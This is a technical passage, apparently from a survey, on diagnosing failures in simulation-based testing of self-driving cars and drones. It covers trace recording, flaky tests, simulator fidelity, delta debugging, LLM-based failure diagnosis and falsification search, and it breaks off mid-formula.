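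Agrawal and colleagues warn that the same telemetry can have different causes, depending on the mission phase, the controller's mode, the state of the position estimate and the environment. Suppose the canyon drone's log shows its position moving three metres left within a second. The mission plan may have called for a left turn, the avoidance module may have steered around a tree, or a gust may have pushed the drone. The drone may also not have moved at all, if a satellite signal bouncing off the canyon wall shifted its position estimate.

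A full trace can separate these explanations. If only the estimate was wrong, the drone's true position in the simulator did not shift. The wind record shows whether there was a gust, and the two sets of waypoints show whether the turn was planned and, if so, by which module. With only the position log, a program that writes the next scenario would have to guess the cause, and it might use its next ten runs to test stronger gusts when the problem was the positioning signal.

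The recorder also has to save entries often enough for the robustness margin to be reliable. If it saves one entry per second, a car at 2 m/s moves two metres between entries and could briefly come within 1.5 metres of the bike without the trace showing it. At twenty entries per second, the car moves only ten centimetres between entries.

Even precise timestamps may not show what information the system acted on. Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving system, consists of modules that exchange messages over a shared channel, the message bus. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the bus instead of adding code to the modules, since extra code could slow down time-critical software. But messages arrive with varying delays, so the planning module may have used an old position when a newer one was already on the bus. DeFT therefore searches for the combination of messages that makes the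 planner reproduce the plan. This search would be unnecessary if each plan came with a list of the messages used to produce it.

### Rebuilding one timeline from several logs

The problem is harder when a vehicle combines software from different platforms, each with its own log. *BA-TRACE* (Ito, Iwakami et al., 2026) deals with cars that use both ROS 2, open-source software common in robotics, and AUTOSAR Adaptive, a platform for production vehicles. The two use different messaging protocols, so a program called a bridge translates between them. Neither platform's log covers the whole path from the sensors to the brakes.

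BA-TRACE rebuilds that path from four sources: the ROS 2 log, the AUTOSAR log, the configuration files that define how the AUTOSAR programs depend on one another, and records from the bridge. The bridge is the only component that handles each message in both forms. Ito and colleagues modified it to record when a message crosses and attach an identifier, so BA-TRACE can match entries on the two sides and merge everything into one graph.

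They tried this in a simulation in which another vehicle overtakes the car, cuts in and brakes hard. Laser-scanner data went from the ROS 2 side across the bridge to an object detector on the AUTOSAR side. The result came back across the bridge and, if the detector had found an obstacle, led to a command to stop. Ito and colleagues measured how much of the expected path the merged trace contained:

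coverage = expected connections found in the trace ÷ all expected connections

The coverage was 100%. The merged trace also showed that the scanner data took 7.62 milliseconds on average to reach the detector, while the much smaller results took 0.59 milliseconds to come back. A car at 20 m/s travels about 15 centimetres in 7.62 milliseconds, so that delay would not explain a car braking several metres too late. When the detector found nothing, the path ended before the stop command, which would help an engineer tell a missed obstacle from an ignored one.

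The test covered a single scenario, with the simulator and all the driving software on one cloud machine. This kept network delays out of the measurements, but a car with several computers would also need to synchronise their clocks. The cloud setup helps with repeat runs because engineers can start each one from a copy of the same machine image, with identical drivers and libraries. Full coverage means only that the data took the expected path. A detector that recognised the other vehicle too late could also achieve full coverage, and Ito and colleagues present the result as evidence of traceability, not of safety.

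### When the same scenario gives a different result

A test is *flaky* if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails even though nobody has changed anything. Fixed seeds don't prevent this. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists physics calculations, image rendering and concurrency among the causes. With concurrency, several parts of the simulator run at the same time and may finish in a different order. The order can change how results are rounded, and a tiny difference in another car's position can grow until it affects whether there is a collision.

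Three studies measured how often results changed in driving simulators, each with ten runs per scenario:

| Study | Simulator and driving software | Scenarios | Share with a changed result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amini and colleagues | CARLA, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 4–16% |
| | CARLA, Pylot | 1,000 | 0–6% |
| | CARLA, Transfuser | 100 | 0–40% |
| | BeamNG, built-in autopilot | 1,000 | 22–74% |
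| | BeamNG, built-in autopilot on an empty single-lane road | 1,000 | 1% |
| Osikowicz and colleagues | CARLA, TransFuser++ | 220 | 43.6% |
| | MetaDrive, built-in driver | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Huai and colleagues | Apollo, built-in simulator | 658 that first ended in a collision | 28.4% |

The ranges in the first four rows cover four separate requirements, such as staying in lane and keeping a distance from other vehicles. Osikowicz and colleagues define flakiness more loosely than the others. They count a scenario as flaky if the number of violations changes, so their 43.6% can include scenarios that failed every time but with different numbers of violations.

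The rate at which verdicts change can vary widely between setups, even with the same simulator and driver. In BeamNG, the lane-keeping verdict changed in 669 of 1,000 scenarios in a small town with traffic, but in only 9 of 1,000 on the empty road. Osikowicz and colleagues also compared traces step by step to find where they first differed. In CARLA, 217 of the 220 scenarios had diverged by the third observation, which suggests the cause is how the simulator sets up the scene. Fixing that step might remove much of the divergence.

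Drone simulations vary too. In PX4 tests, Khatiri and colleagues saw drones take different routes around the same obstacles, and verdicts often changed in borderline cases. A loop that builds on near misses selects these cases, so it will probably include more flaky scenarios than a random sample would suggest.

A failure can be real even if it doesn't recur when the scenario is rerun. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky scenarios and found physically impossible behaviour in only one, where the streets disappeared from under the car. In 28, the runs differed but all looked like normal driving. Huai and colleagues describe an Apollo car that sometimes turned left from a lane meant for going straight and hit the vehicle beside it. The collision happened in only 4 of 20 runs, but that is still a serious fault.

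### What chance failures do to a loop

Suppose a simulator glitch makes an otherwise safe scenario fail in 5% of runs. In 200 runs, it will cause about 10 spurious failures. In one-shot testing, the result is ten misleading entries in a report. A loop that writes ten variations on each failure will run 100 more tests, and about five of those will also fail by chance, making a nonexistent weakness look real.

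The obvious remedy is to repeat runs. If engineers run every scenario three times and count a failure only when at least two runs fail, the chance of a spurious failure drops to:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725

That leaves one or two among the 200 scenarios. It also takes 400 extra runs, which at five minutes each is about 33 hours on one machine.

Repeating only the failures takes much less time. One repeat of each of the ten takes 50 minutes and leaves an average of 0.5 spurious failures. But if engineers dismiss any failure that doesn't recur, they will also dismiss a collision like Apollo's four times out of five. Ten repeats of each failure take about eight hours and give a rough failure rate rather than a single pass or fail. A fault that appears in 20% of runs still has an 11% chance of not recurring in any of the ten.

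*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) discarded the 1% to 5% of its test cases that were flaky. That is reasonable when building a dataset, but in a closed loop it would throw away real intermittent faults.

Repeating every scenario finds failures that a single run misses, but it takes more simulations per failure. With Pylot in CARLA, Amini and colleagues compared running each of 1,000 random scenarios once with running each ten times and keeping the worst result. The number of scenarios that broke the distance requirement rose from 19 to 66, but the number of simulations per failing scenario rose from 53 to about 150. New scenarios were therefore a better use of the time for finding as many failing scenarios as possible.

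Amini and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a scenario's scores would vary. A search that repeated a scenario only when the classifiers predicted variation needed about 3,600 to 4,400 simulations instead of 10,000. Its results were better than when every scenario was run once, but worse than when every scenario was run ten times. The training data came from 10,000 earlier simulations in each setup, so this method saves simulations only if engineers keep using the same setup. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest a smaller check before the main tests, in which 30 scenarios are run ten times each. This takes 25 hours at five minutes per run.

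Huai and colleagues avoid the randomness by replaying the recorded messages to Apollo's planning module alone. The planner gives the same output for the same input, so the replay reproduced the faulty plan for all 658 collisions every time. Rerunning the full scenarios reproduced 86% to 91% of the collisions in each round, but only 471 recurred in every round. Replay is therefore a good way to confirm a faulty decision, but it cannot test a new version of the scenario, because the recorded messages do not change when the car does something different.

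### Cheap and detailed simulators

A detailed simulator generates camera images or laser-scanner data and models the vehicle's physics closely. A simpler one may give the driving software the exact positions of obstacles and use a basic formula for the car's motion. This runs faster, but it cannot reveal a collision caused by the software failing to recognise a pedestrian.

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator. Runs in the less computationally demanding simulator were 1.8 to 4 times faster. The pass/fail results matched in 78.5% of scenarios with the driving system Autoware Mini and in 62.3% with FrenetiX. Most of these matches were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators, and only 6.5% to 25.4% of the failures in one also occurred in the other. Each scenario ran once per simulator, so some of the disagreement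 is probably ordinary flakiness.

SimFusion tries to get the best of both. It learns from scenarios that engineers have run in both simulators, and then predicts whether the two would agree on a new one. If so, it uses the cheap simulator, and otherwise the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues gave each method the same search time and counted only failures that occurred in the detailed simulator:

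| Average failures per search | Cheap only | Detailed only | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking for a pedestrian | 17 | 76 | 247 |
| Another car cuts in | 0 | 129 | 177 |
| Lane change on a motorway | 6 | 16 | 44 |

The simpler simulator did badly on its own even though it ran the most tests. In the cut-in scenario, it ran about 610 tests per search and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. A loop that relied on it alone would have refined the wrong scenarios.

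SimFusion's results leave out training time, which was 7.4 hours of paired runs for Autoware Mini. Spreading that time over six searches raises the time per failure in the braking scenario from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the 142 seconds with the detailed simulator alone. SimFusion also misses failures. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less detailed simulator and reran them in the detailed one, where 20% failed in the braking case and 16% with FrenetiX.

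*Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) proposes trusting a failure more if it occurs in two simulators. This makes sense when both simulators are detailed and have different quirks. If one is low-fidelity, the approach would discard most of the failures that Sorokin and colleagues found, including any that depend on realistic sensors.

### From the simulator to a physical vehicle

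A failure in a detailed simulator may not happen in the physical world. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) tested this with a six-rotor drone that ran the same version of PX4 as the simulation. The researchers retried six of the simulated failures in flight, and four showed the same behaviour. In one, the drone switched rapidly between landing and following its onboard computer's commands, and the test pilot had to step in to prevent a crash.

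Four out of six is encouraging, but the sample is small and the researchers retried failures only where it was safe. These failures also arose when the software switched between flight modes, and such faults depend less on accurate simulation of wind or camera images than many others do. A failure in which the drone loses sight of a person behind foliage would be a harder test of the simulator.

ANYbotics' evidence on the gap between simulation and reality is mostly engineers' opinions. Khatiri and colleagues surveyed eight engineers, of whom four had no concerns about the gap and four had marginal ones. Their concerns included sensor noise, moving objects, and simulated obstacles shaped like neat boxes and cylinders, which are rare in real factories. One engineer would still retest on the real robot. That seems wise, since field tests of the company's released navigation software revealed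 two new types of failure, which the team then had to recreate in simulation.

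## Finding out from the trace why the system failed

Suppose a trace ends with the car hitting the bike. Before anyone writes the next scenario, they need to work out what the collision means. It saves effort to ask these questions in order:

1. Was the run valid?
2. Did the car break a requirement?
3. Could any system have avoided it?
4. What caused it?
5. Is it the same failure as an earlier one?

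It makes sense to discard invalid runs early, because a program can check validity in seconds, while finding a cause may take dozens of simulations. *SPHINX* (Do, Cao and colleagues, 2026) lists useful validity checks. Every vehicle has to start on a drivable surface without touching anything, the simulation has to reach its planned end without an error, and no vehicle may roll over or lose its grip for reasons unrelated to the failure under study.

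Researchers have paid much less attention to the causes of failures than to finding them. For *A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Shaw, Pennada and colleagues (2026) searched for work published between 2015 and early 2025 and found only 15 original studies to include.

### When the oracle is wrong

An oracle can raise a false alarm by failing a run in which the system behaved well, or miss a failure by passing a run in which the system behaved badly.

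A car can fail the requirement to always stay more than 1.5 metres from the bike without doing anything wrong. If the car is waiting at a red light and the cyclist squeezes past at 0.8 metres, the robustness margin is −0.7 and the car fails. An engineer could apply the requirement only while the car is moving, but then a car that stops in the bike's path might pass, unless another requirement covers that case.

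*Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a real bug in Apollo. Apollo wrongly predicted that a nearly stationary vehicle would get in the way, so the car stayed behind that vehicle even though there was room to overtake. Because the car hit nothing, a collision check would miss the bug, and only a requirement to complete the task would reveal it.

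An oracle can also miss a failure by relying on the system's own record of events. Duvvuru and colleagues mention a drone that was following a person on an electric scooter when a dog crossed the path. The drone began tracking the dog and crashed into a tree. The tracker's output may have shown a target in view the whole time. A better oracle would use the person's true position, which the simulator can supply.

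Even a low rate of false alarms can cause a lot of wasted work when real failures are rare. If 20 of 1,000 runs are real failures, an oracle that catches 90% of them and wrongly fails 3% of the good runs will report 18 real failures and about 29 false ones. A loop that acts on every report will spend most of its effort on behaviour that was acceptable. Investigating the reports tends to expose the false alarms but not the failures the oracle missed, so testers also need to review a sample of the runs that passed.

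### Whether any system could have avoided it

Some collisions reveal nothing about the software because no driver could have prevented them. For an obstacle that appears ahead, the simplest check is the stopping distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van 20 metres ahead of a car travelling at 15 m/s. The car reacts in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s². It covers 7.5 metres before it starts to brake and another 18.75 metres while braking, so it needs 26.25 metres to stop. Braking alone cannot prevent the collision, although it reduces the speed at impact to about 8.7 m/s.

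The software may still be at fault. At 12 m/s the car would have stopped in 18 metres, so the fault may be that it drove too fast past a van that blocked its view. It may also have had room to swerve. An engineer should call a collision unavoidable only if neither steering nor a reasonable approach speed would have prevented it.

The 20 metres also has to be the distance at which the pedestrian became visible, not the distance at which the software detected them. If the pedestrian was in plain view from 40 metres and the software did not recognise them until 20 metres, the collision was avoidable and the fault was late recognition.

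Stopping distance is not enough to judge every case, because a car that stops in front of a wrong-way driver may still get hit. Do and colleagues exclude scenarios in which the car cannot avoid a collision, such as a vehicle being forced to drive the wrong way into oncoming traffic, yet one of their five test situations involves a wrong-way driver. Both choices can make sense, because a wrong-way driver who is visible from far away leaves the car time to move aside, while one who comes round a blind corner does not. A general rule against wrong-way driving would exclude both scenarios, so someone has to check the distances in each one.

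Another approach is to run the same scenario with a different system. Zheng and colleagues kept a test case only if a reference version of Apollo passed it and the faulty version failed. One pass proves that the failure was avoidable. If every available system fails, the failure may still have been avoidable, since the systems may all share the same weakness.

### Changing one thing at a time

In a *matched run*, the engineer repeats the failed run, changing only one suspected cause. *ROCAS* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with LAV, an open-source driving system. The car was driving through a roundabout behind a red truck when it braked to a halt for no obvious reason. When Feng and colleagues removed the truck and replayed the scene, the car drove through without stopping.

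They then put the truck back and changed the car's settings. One part of LAV uses camera images to estimate the probability that the car should brake, and the car brakes if the estimate exceeds 0.1. The estimate is normally close to zero, but with the truck in view it hovered around 0.2. Raising the threshold to 0.5 prevented the stop, but raising the maximum speed made no difference.

Trying every setting this way would take too long, since Apollo has more than 1,100. Feng and colleagues therefore compare the messages that the software's modules exchanged in the failed run and the matched run. They look for the module whose messages diverged first, and change only that module's settings. They tried the method on 144 accidents of 12 types, and report that it can identify the responsible setting in each.

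Changing a setting may prevent the failure and still be the wrong fix. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, LAV might ignore some real red lights. Because verdicts can change between runs of the same test, the engineer should run both versions several times before concluding that the change prevented the failure.

Matched runs work best when there is already a suspect. When there are many possible causes, engineers can use *delta debugging*, which removes conditions from a failing test for as long as the failure persists. Here is how it might go for the canyon drone, with invented results:

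| Run | Disturbances | Result | What the engineer does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foliage, gusts, weak signal | Loses the person | Removes the gusts |
| 2 | Foliage, weak signal | Loses the person | Leaves the gusts out and removes the foliage |
| 3 | Weak signal | Keeps the person | Puts the foliage back and removes the weak signal |
| 4 | Foliage | Keeps the person | Puts the weak signal back and stops |

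The result is a scenario with foliage and a weak signal. It is *1-minimal*, which means that removing any single condition makes the failure disappear.

Twenty disturbances can be combined in more than a million ways, so testing every combination is impractical. The standard algorithm, given in *Finding Failure Causes through Automated Testing*, instead removes disturbances in large groups. It splits the list in half and tests each half. If neither half causes the failure on its own, it divides the list into smaller groups and tests each group, as well as the full list with each group left out. If one disturbance out of sixteen causes the failure, the algorithm finds it in at most eight runs.

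The engineer can also weaken a condition instead of removing it. Suppose the weak signal shifts the drone's estimated position by 8 metres. The drone copes with a shift of 4 metres, fails at 6 and copes at 5, so the limit lies between 5 and 6 metres. This assumes that a larger shift is always harder to handle.

The drone example shows that this failure can happen without gusts, but strong gusts might also make the drone lose the person, even in open terrain with a perfect signal. The four runs would not reveal this, because none of them tested gusts alone. Delta debugging finds one sufficient set of conditions, and which set it finds can depend on what it removes first.

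Chance failures make this harder, since a condition may seem unnecessary only because the run without it happened to fail. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* deals with this by running each candidate 30 times in its main experiments. A faster version tries a shorter test after a single run, confirms it with repeated runs later, and goes back if the confirmation fails. The researchers tried this on a small wheeled robot, a robotic arm and software that assigns lifts to passengers.

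In their worked example, the robot leaves its track at the 17th of 20 waypoints. Starting it at the 9th or the 13th waypoint still produces the failure, but starting it at the 15th does not. The shortest failing run they found starts at the 14th, so an engineer has four waypoints to examine instead of seventeen.

In all six lift scenarios, the shortened tests also reproduced the failure more often than the originals. The researchers attribute this to shorter runs leaving out stretches where chance could make the system behave differently. Reproducing the failure more often is especially useful in a closed loop, because two versions of a scenario are easier to compare when the original fails nearly every time.

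### Recognising the same failure

Delta debugging only works if the reduced test produces the same failure as the original. If the drone loses the person in the original run but hits a tree in the shortened one, the engineer has found a second problem and is no closer to explaining the first.

The flaky-test researchers grouped failures by clustering runs on measured features, such as where the robot left the track. The choice of clustering method had a large effect. In one set of failures, the robot's positions varied by only about 5 centimetres, which is negligible for that robot, yet one common method split them into three groups while another put them all in one. Splitting one failure into several groups makes the algorithm reject acceptable reductions, and merging two failures lets it drift from one to the other.

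The same problem arises when an engineer compares a new failure with old ones. If ten collisions share a cause, one regression scenario may be enough, and the other nine would add little but simulation time. If delta debugging reduces two failures to the same conditions, that is good evidence that they share a cause. It is better evidence if a software change made to fix one also fixes the other.

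### Looking inside the system

Two collisions can look alike from the outside even though the software failed in different ways. Do and colleagues make this the central argument for SPHINX, a system that diagnoses a driving policy and then generates scenarios to match the diagnosis. A driving policy is learned software that turns sensor data into steering, throttle and brake commands. Many testing methods score each scenario with a single number, the loss, which is higher the worse the policy performs. But a scenario where the policy recognised another vehicle too late can have the same loss as one where it saw the vehicle in time and steered erratically. A search for high losses cannot distinguish these failures, and may keep producing one kind while missing the other.

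SPHINX therefore collects evidence from inside the policy for every frame of the run:

- *Visual attribution* estimates which parts of the camera image influenced the decision. SPHINX calculates how much of this influence came from irrelevant areas. If only 30% came from the road and relevant vehicles, the mismatch is 0.7.
- *Uncertainty* measures how much the policy's commands vary when SPHINX runs it several times on the same frame with small random changes. SPHINX uses entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of runs that gave each command. If half the runs steer left and half steer right, the entropy is 0.69. If they all agree, it is zero.
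- *Instability* measures how far the steering, throttle and brake commands moved since the previous frame.

SPHINX uses a weighted sum of the three scores to pick out suspicious frames. It gives a window of frames around each one to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. The model labels the policy's behaviour as reasonable, hesitant or unreasonable, and writes a diagnosis that covers the type of failure, the visual evidence, the pattern of control and the other road user involved.

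In one of Do and colleagues' examples, a wrong-way driver approaches and the policy keeps the throttle slightly open. It is still not braking at frame 179, then brakes with full force at frame 180, too late. The instability score at frame 180 is about 1.0, almost all of it from the brake, but by then braking hard was the right thing to do. The mistake came earlier, when the commands were steady and the instability score would have been low. The model therefore needs the whole window, not only the frame with the highest score.

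The diagnosis for this case was that the policy did not slow down, paid too little attention to the approaching car, hesitated, and did not treat the car as a threat. Most of that fits the recorded commands. The diagnosis also included oscillation, but in the five frames that Do and colleagues show, the steering stayed almost perfectly straight until the last one. Other frames may have shown oscillation. If they did not, this part of the diagnosis goes beyond the evidence.

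Do and colleagues also checked whether the attribution was accurate. When they covered the image areas it had marked as important, the policy's steering changed clearly, while covering the same number of random patches had almost no effect. This sensible test supports the attribution, though they report it for only a single sequence of 13 frames. It does not show whether the written diagnosis based on the attribution is correct.

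Engineers can inspect a system's internals more easily when its software consists of separate modules, because they can read the messages between modules. It is still hard to tell which module failed because, as Shaw and colleagues point out, a module may run thousands of times in one scenario, and nobody has defined what counts as a pass for each run. In the overtaking example, Apollo's prediction module wrongly predicted that a vehicle would get in the way, and the planner responded correctly to that prediction by staying behind the vehicle.

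### What SPHINX's gains show about diagnosis

After diagnosing a policy, SPHINX generates new scenarios and retrains the policy on them. Do and colleagues compared this with two other methods. In ChatScene, an LLM turns written descriptions into simulations. In LLM-Attacker, LLM agents choose which vehicles should endanger the car, and repeat this in a loop. The table gives the average share of test scenarios that each policy completed without an infraction:

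| Driving policy | Before retraining | ChatScene | LLM-Attacker | SPHINX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 22.1% | 41.9% | 57.5% | 85.7% |
| TransFuser | 31.0% | 49.8% | 65.3% | 88.3% |
| TCP | 37.1% | 54.4% | 70.1% | 93.4% |
| RAP-ResNet | 30.8% | 52.9% | 68.2% | 92.1% |

SPHINX beat the better of the other methods by 23 to 28 percentage points. These large gains suggest that SPHINX produces good training scenarios, but they are much weaker evidence that its diagnoses are correct.

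Do and colleagues did not run SPHINX without the diagnosis, so the improvement might come from other parts of the system, such as the way it repairs broken scenarios or the corrective driving it adds to the training data. A fairer test would keep everything else the same and give the scenario generator a diagnosis from a different failure. If the gains shrank, that would show that the content of the diagnosis matters.

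The comparison also does not directly test the argument about loss. Do and colleagues describe ChatScene and LLM-Attacker as relying mainly on an LLM's general knowledge of traffic, so neither searches only for high losses. The test set combined scenarios from all three methods, including SPHINX, and this may have favoured policies trained on similar scenarios.

A higher success rate shows that the policy improved. But someone validating a fixed policy would rather know how many distinct weaknesses SPHINX found per simulation, which Do and colleagues do not report.

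### How well language models read traces

AutoSimTest, the chain of LLM agents that Duvvuru and colleagues built for drones, includes an agent that only analyses flight logs. The first agent drafts a scenario using a database of about 200 past drone incidents, and a person reviews the draft. Two more agents turn the scenario into a mission for the drone and settings for the simulator. After the flight, the analysis agent chooses which of the log's hundreds of parameters to examine, plots them, and has a vision model write a report on the plots.

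Duvvuru and colleagues tried the chain on two drones, one with the PX4 autopilot and one with ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot. Both had to patrol New York City in a 15 m/s wind. The generated missions ran in both simulators without manual changes. This shows that the agents can write files that work for different systems, but it doesn't measure how well they interpret what happened in a flight.

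To test the analysis agent, Duvvuru and colleagues made seven PX4 logs, each with one artificial fault in a component such as the GPS, barometer or battery. The agent identified the problem in all seven.

Seven correct answers out of seven do not establish 100% accuracy. An agent that was right only 65% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting that score. Every log contained a fault, so the test could not reveal false alarms, and an agent that always reported a fault would have done just as well. The agent may also have known where to look, since the example questions for the accelerometer log were all about acceleration. The scoring was also generous. For the log with a faulty airspeed sensor, the answer "issues with controlling the airspeed" was counted as correct, although it could lead a developer to check the controller instead of the sensor.

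Four drone developers from the researchers' own network tried the analysis agent. They most valued its ability to find and plot the relevant parameters, because it is often hard to know where to begin. One of them, who had analysed more than 50 flight logs, asked whether the satellite count had been low. The agent plotted the count and also the number of lost messages, which he had not asked for but found interesting. The plots can help developers even if the agent's explanation is wrong, since developers look at the plots themselves.

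AutoSimTest used small models from 2024. Zheng and colleagues used much stronger models in HINT, which diagnoses failures in Apollo. HINT turns the trace into a map of the scene and a written description of what happened. An LLM then suggests which module might be at fault and checks each suggestion against the trace with prepared scripts. HINT identified the right module for eight of nine real bugs. Without the scene description, it identified only three, and half of the attempts ran out of time. The sample is small, but the drop suggests that a table of signals is not enough and that an LLM also needs a description of what was happening around the car.

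HINT can also search the source code. Its top ten suggestions included the faulty function for seven of the nine bugs, compared with five for Claude Code, a general coding agent. All the failures occurred within five seconds of the faulty behaviour, so the results may not apply to problems that build up slowly.

*From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (Seegers, Kneissl and colleagues, 2026) reports the most realistic test, which used 12 real incidents with Volvo's driverless mining trucks. Several LLM analysts studied each incident separately, and the system combined their ideas into a ranked list. The file that engineers later fixed was in the top three in 10 of the 12 cases. A single agent using the same model achieved this in 8 cases, at about a ninth of the cost. With so few cases, the difference between 10 and 8 could be due to chance.

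Explaining the failures was harder. Two Volvo engineers compared the top three explanations with the known fix. One accepted an explanation in nine cases and the other in four. In three cases the system identified the right part of the code, but neither engineer accepted its explanation of what went wrong there. Across all the explanations, the system's own scores had almost no correlation with the engineers' ratings, so they didn't help in deciding which explanations to trust.

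The timelines of events were better. Both engineers judged that the timeline at least narrowed the search to the right area in eight cases, and neither found any timeline misleading. LLMs therefore seem more reliable at finding the relevant part of a trace than at explaining it.

### Testing an explanation that sounds right

An LLM can write a convincing explanation for almost any trace, and it often settles on one too soon. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), a study of LLMs that diagnose faults in cloud computing, calls this anchoring and records it when a model goes straight to a definite cause with fewer than two reasonable alternatives. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) reports that some agents similarly stopped after inspecting a single abnormal component.

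In one of the Volvo incidents, a truck stopped at the edge of a ramp, but in some repeated runs it drove onto the edge. The person who reported it noticed that the truck briefly exceeded its speed limit, and wrongly blamed the speed control. The single agent followed that theory in all three of its explanations. In fact, the truck only looked for dangerous terrain below a certain speed, so the brief excess had switched the search off. An analyst in the larger system, who had not seen the reporter's theory, worked this out.

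Hiding such theories altogether would be a mistake. In another incident, Seegers and colleagues assigned one analyst to check the reporter's theory, and it produced an explanation that no other analyst found and that both engineers gave full marks. Seegers and colleagues also require every analyst to list evidence against its own explanation, or to state that it found none.

Agrawal and colleagues recommend that an LLM cite time windows in the trace, and that it state its uncertainty and offer rival explanations when the evidence is ambiguous. A program can check the citations automatically. If the LLM blames a loss of signal at second 94, for example, the program can look up whether the signal dropped then. This catches invented events, but it can't show that a real event caused the failure.

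To check the cause itself, Agrawal and colleagues want follow-up tests that could prove the explanation wrong. The truck in the roundabout shows how to choose one. Feng and colleagues' explanation was that the truck shared features with a red traffic light. A rival explanation might be that LAV brakes for any large vehicle at that angle. The two explanations make these predictions:

| Follow-up run | If LAV mistakes red for a traffic light | If LAV brakes for large vehicles |
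|---|---|---|
| Remove the truck | Drives on | Drives on |
| Add a second red truck | Brakes | Brakes |
| Paint the truck white | Drives on | Brakes |

Only the test with the white truck can distinguish between the explanations. If the loop added more red trucks, the car would keep braking, and each stop would seem to confirm whichever explanation the loop had started with.

SPHINX has a related weakness, which is that it discards a new scenario if the diagnosed failure condition is no longer present. This is reasonable for collecting training data, but some of the discarded scenarios might have shown that the diagnosis was wrong. A loop meant for validation should keep those runs and record what the explanation predicted for each.

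## Choosing the next scenario by search

Testers can choose the next scenario from a diagnosis or from the robustness margin alone. To use the margin, they run a scenario, measure how close the system came to failing, and look for a scenario that brings it closer. This doesn't require explaining the system's behaviour, so it still works when a trace is hard to interpret or when no run has failed yet.

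### A braking test worked by hand

A car is driving at speed v when a pedestrian steps into the road d metres ahead. The car reacts after 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². If the requirement is to stop before reaching the pedestrian, the margin is the distance available minus the stopping distance:

margin = d − (0.5v + v²/12)

Suppose a tester doesn't know this formula and can only run the simulator:

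| Run | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) | Margin (m) | What the tester does next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40 | 26.7 | Raises the speed |
| 2 | 15 | 40 | 13.8 | Keeps the speed and shortens the distance |
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 3.8 | Shortens the distance again |
| 4 | 15 | 25 | −1.3 | Stops, because the car has hit the pedestrian |

The first three runs all passed, but their margins show that both changes were in the right direction.

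A tester could instead pick scenarios at random, with speeds from 8 to 16 m/s and distances from 20 to 60 metres. About 4.6% of these scenarios fail, so finding a failure would take 22 runs on average. The search took four runs, but this example is unusually easy because it has only two parameters, the margin changes smoothly, and the tester guessed the right direction each time.

### Following the margin to a failure

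Falsification tools automate this process. As *Two-Layered Falsification of Hybrid Systems guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* explains, the margin turns the hunt for a failure into an optimisation problem, in which the aim is to find the scenario with the lowest margin. Annapureddy, Liu and colleagues, in *S-TaLiRo*, describe an early tool that works this way. A sampler proposes an input, the simulator returns a trace, and the tool computes the margin, which the sampler uses to choose the next input. A simple version of such a search looks like this:

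```
current = a random scenario
run current and compute its margin
repeat until a run fails or the budget runs out:
    candidate = current with small random changes
    run candidate and compute its margin
    if candidate has the lower margin:
        current = candidate
    otherwise:
        current = candidate, but only with some probability
return the scenario with the lowest margin found
```

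The program sometimes accepts a worse scenario because otherwise it could get stuck at one where every small change raises the margin, even though a failure exists elsewhere. In simulated annealing, a common version of this search, the probability of accepting a worse scenario is:

exp(−increase in margin ÷ temperature)

The "temperature" is a setting that the program lowers over time. The program accepts an increase of 2 metres 61% of the time at a temperature of 4, but 2% of the time at 0.5.

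Many scenarios include inputs that change during the run, such as wind or throttle. Tools describe each of these inputs with a few *control points*, which are its values at certain moments. The search chooses these values, and a curve connects them. Annapureddy and colleagues tested S-TaLiRo on a model of a heating system with ten rooms and four heaters, where the search had to choose ten starting temperatures and four control points. It found a run in which a room got too cold, with a margin of −0.429. When S-TaLiRo finds no failure, it returns the run with the lowest margin for developers to examine. Breach, another Matlab toolbox, also offers several optimisation algorithms for falsifying signal temporal logic requirements, according to its web page at Verimag.

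*VERIFAI* (Dreossi, Fremont and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit that works with the Scenic language. It distinguishes between passive samplers, which ignore earlier results, and active samplers, which use them. In one test, a simulated car had to change lanes to avoid traffic cones and a broken-down car behind them. The search could vary the positions of the objects, the colour of the broken-down car, and the speed and reaction time of the car under test. It found that the neural network failed to detect the cones when the broken-down car was orange, so the lane change began too late and the car crashed.

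One of VerifAI's active samplers uses the *cross-entropy method*. It divides each parameter's range into equal buckets and gradually samples more often from the buckets that produce failures. In the braking test, suppose the speed buckets are 2 m/s wide and the distance buckets are 10 metres wide. All the failures are in the shortest-distance bucket, and 86% of them are also in the fastest-speed bucket. If the sampler comes to draw only from those two buckets, about 63% of its runs will fail, compared with 4.6% at first. A tester who suspects which buckets contain failures can speed this up by giving them higher probabilities at the start, as *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020) suggests.

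The drawback is that the sampler would then miss the other 14% of failures, which happen at lower speeds. Viswanadha, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Parallel and Multi-Objective Falsification with Scenic and VerifAI*, address this with a *multi-armed bandit* sampler, named after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. For each parameter, it picks the bucket with the highest score:

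score = share of the bucket's runs that failed + √(2 × ln(total runs) ÷ runs in the bucket)

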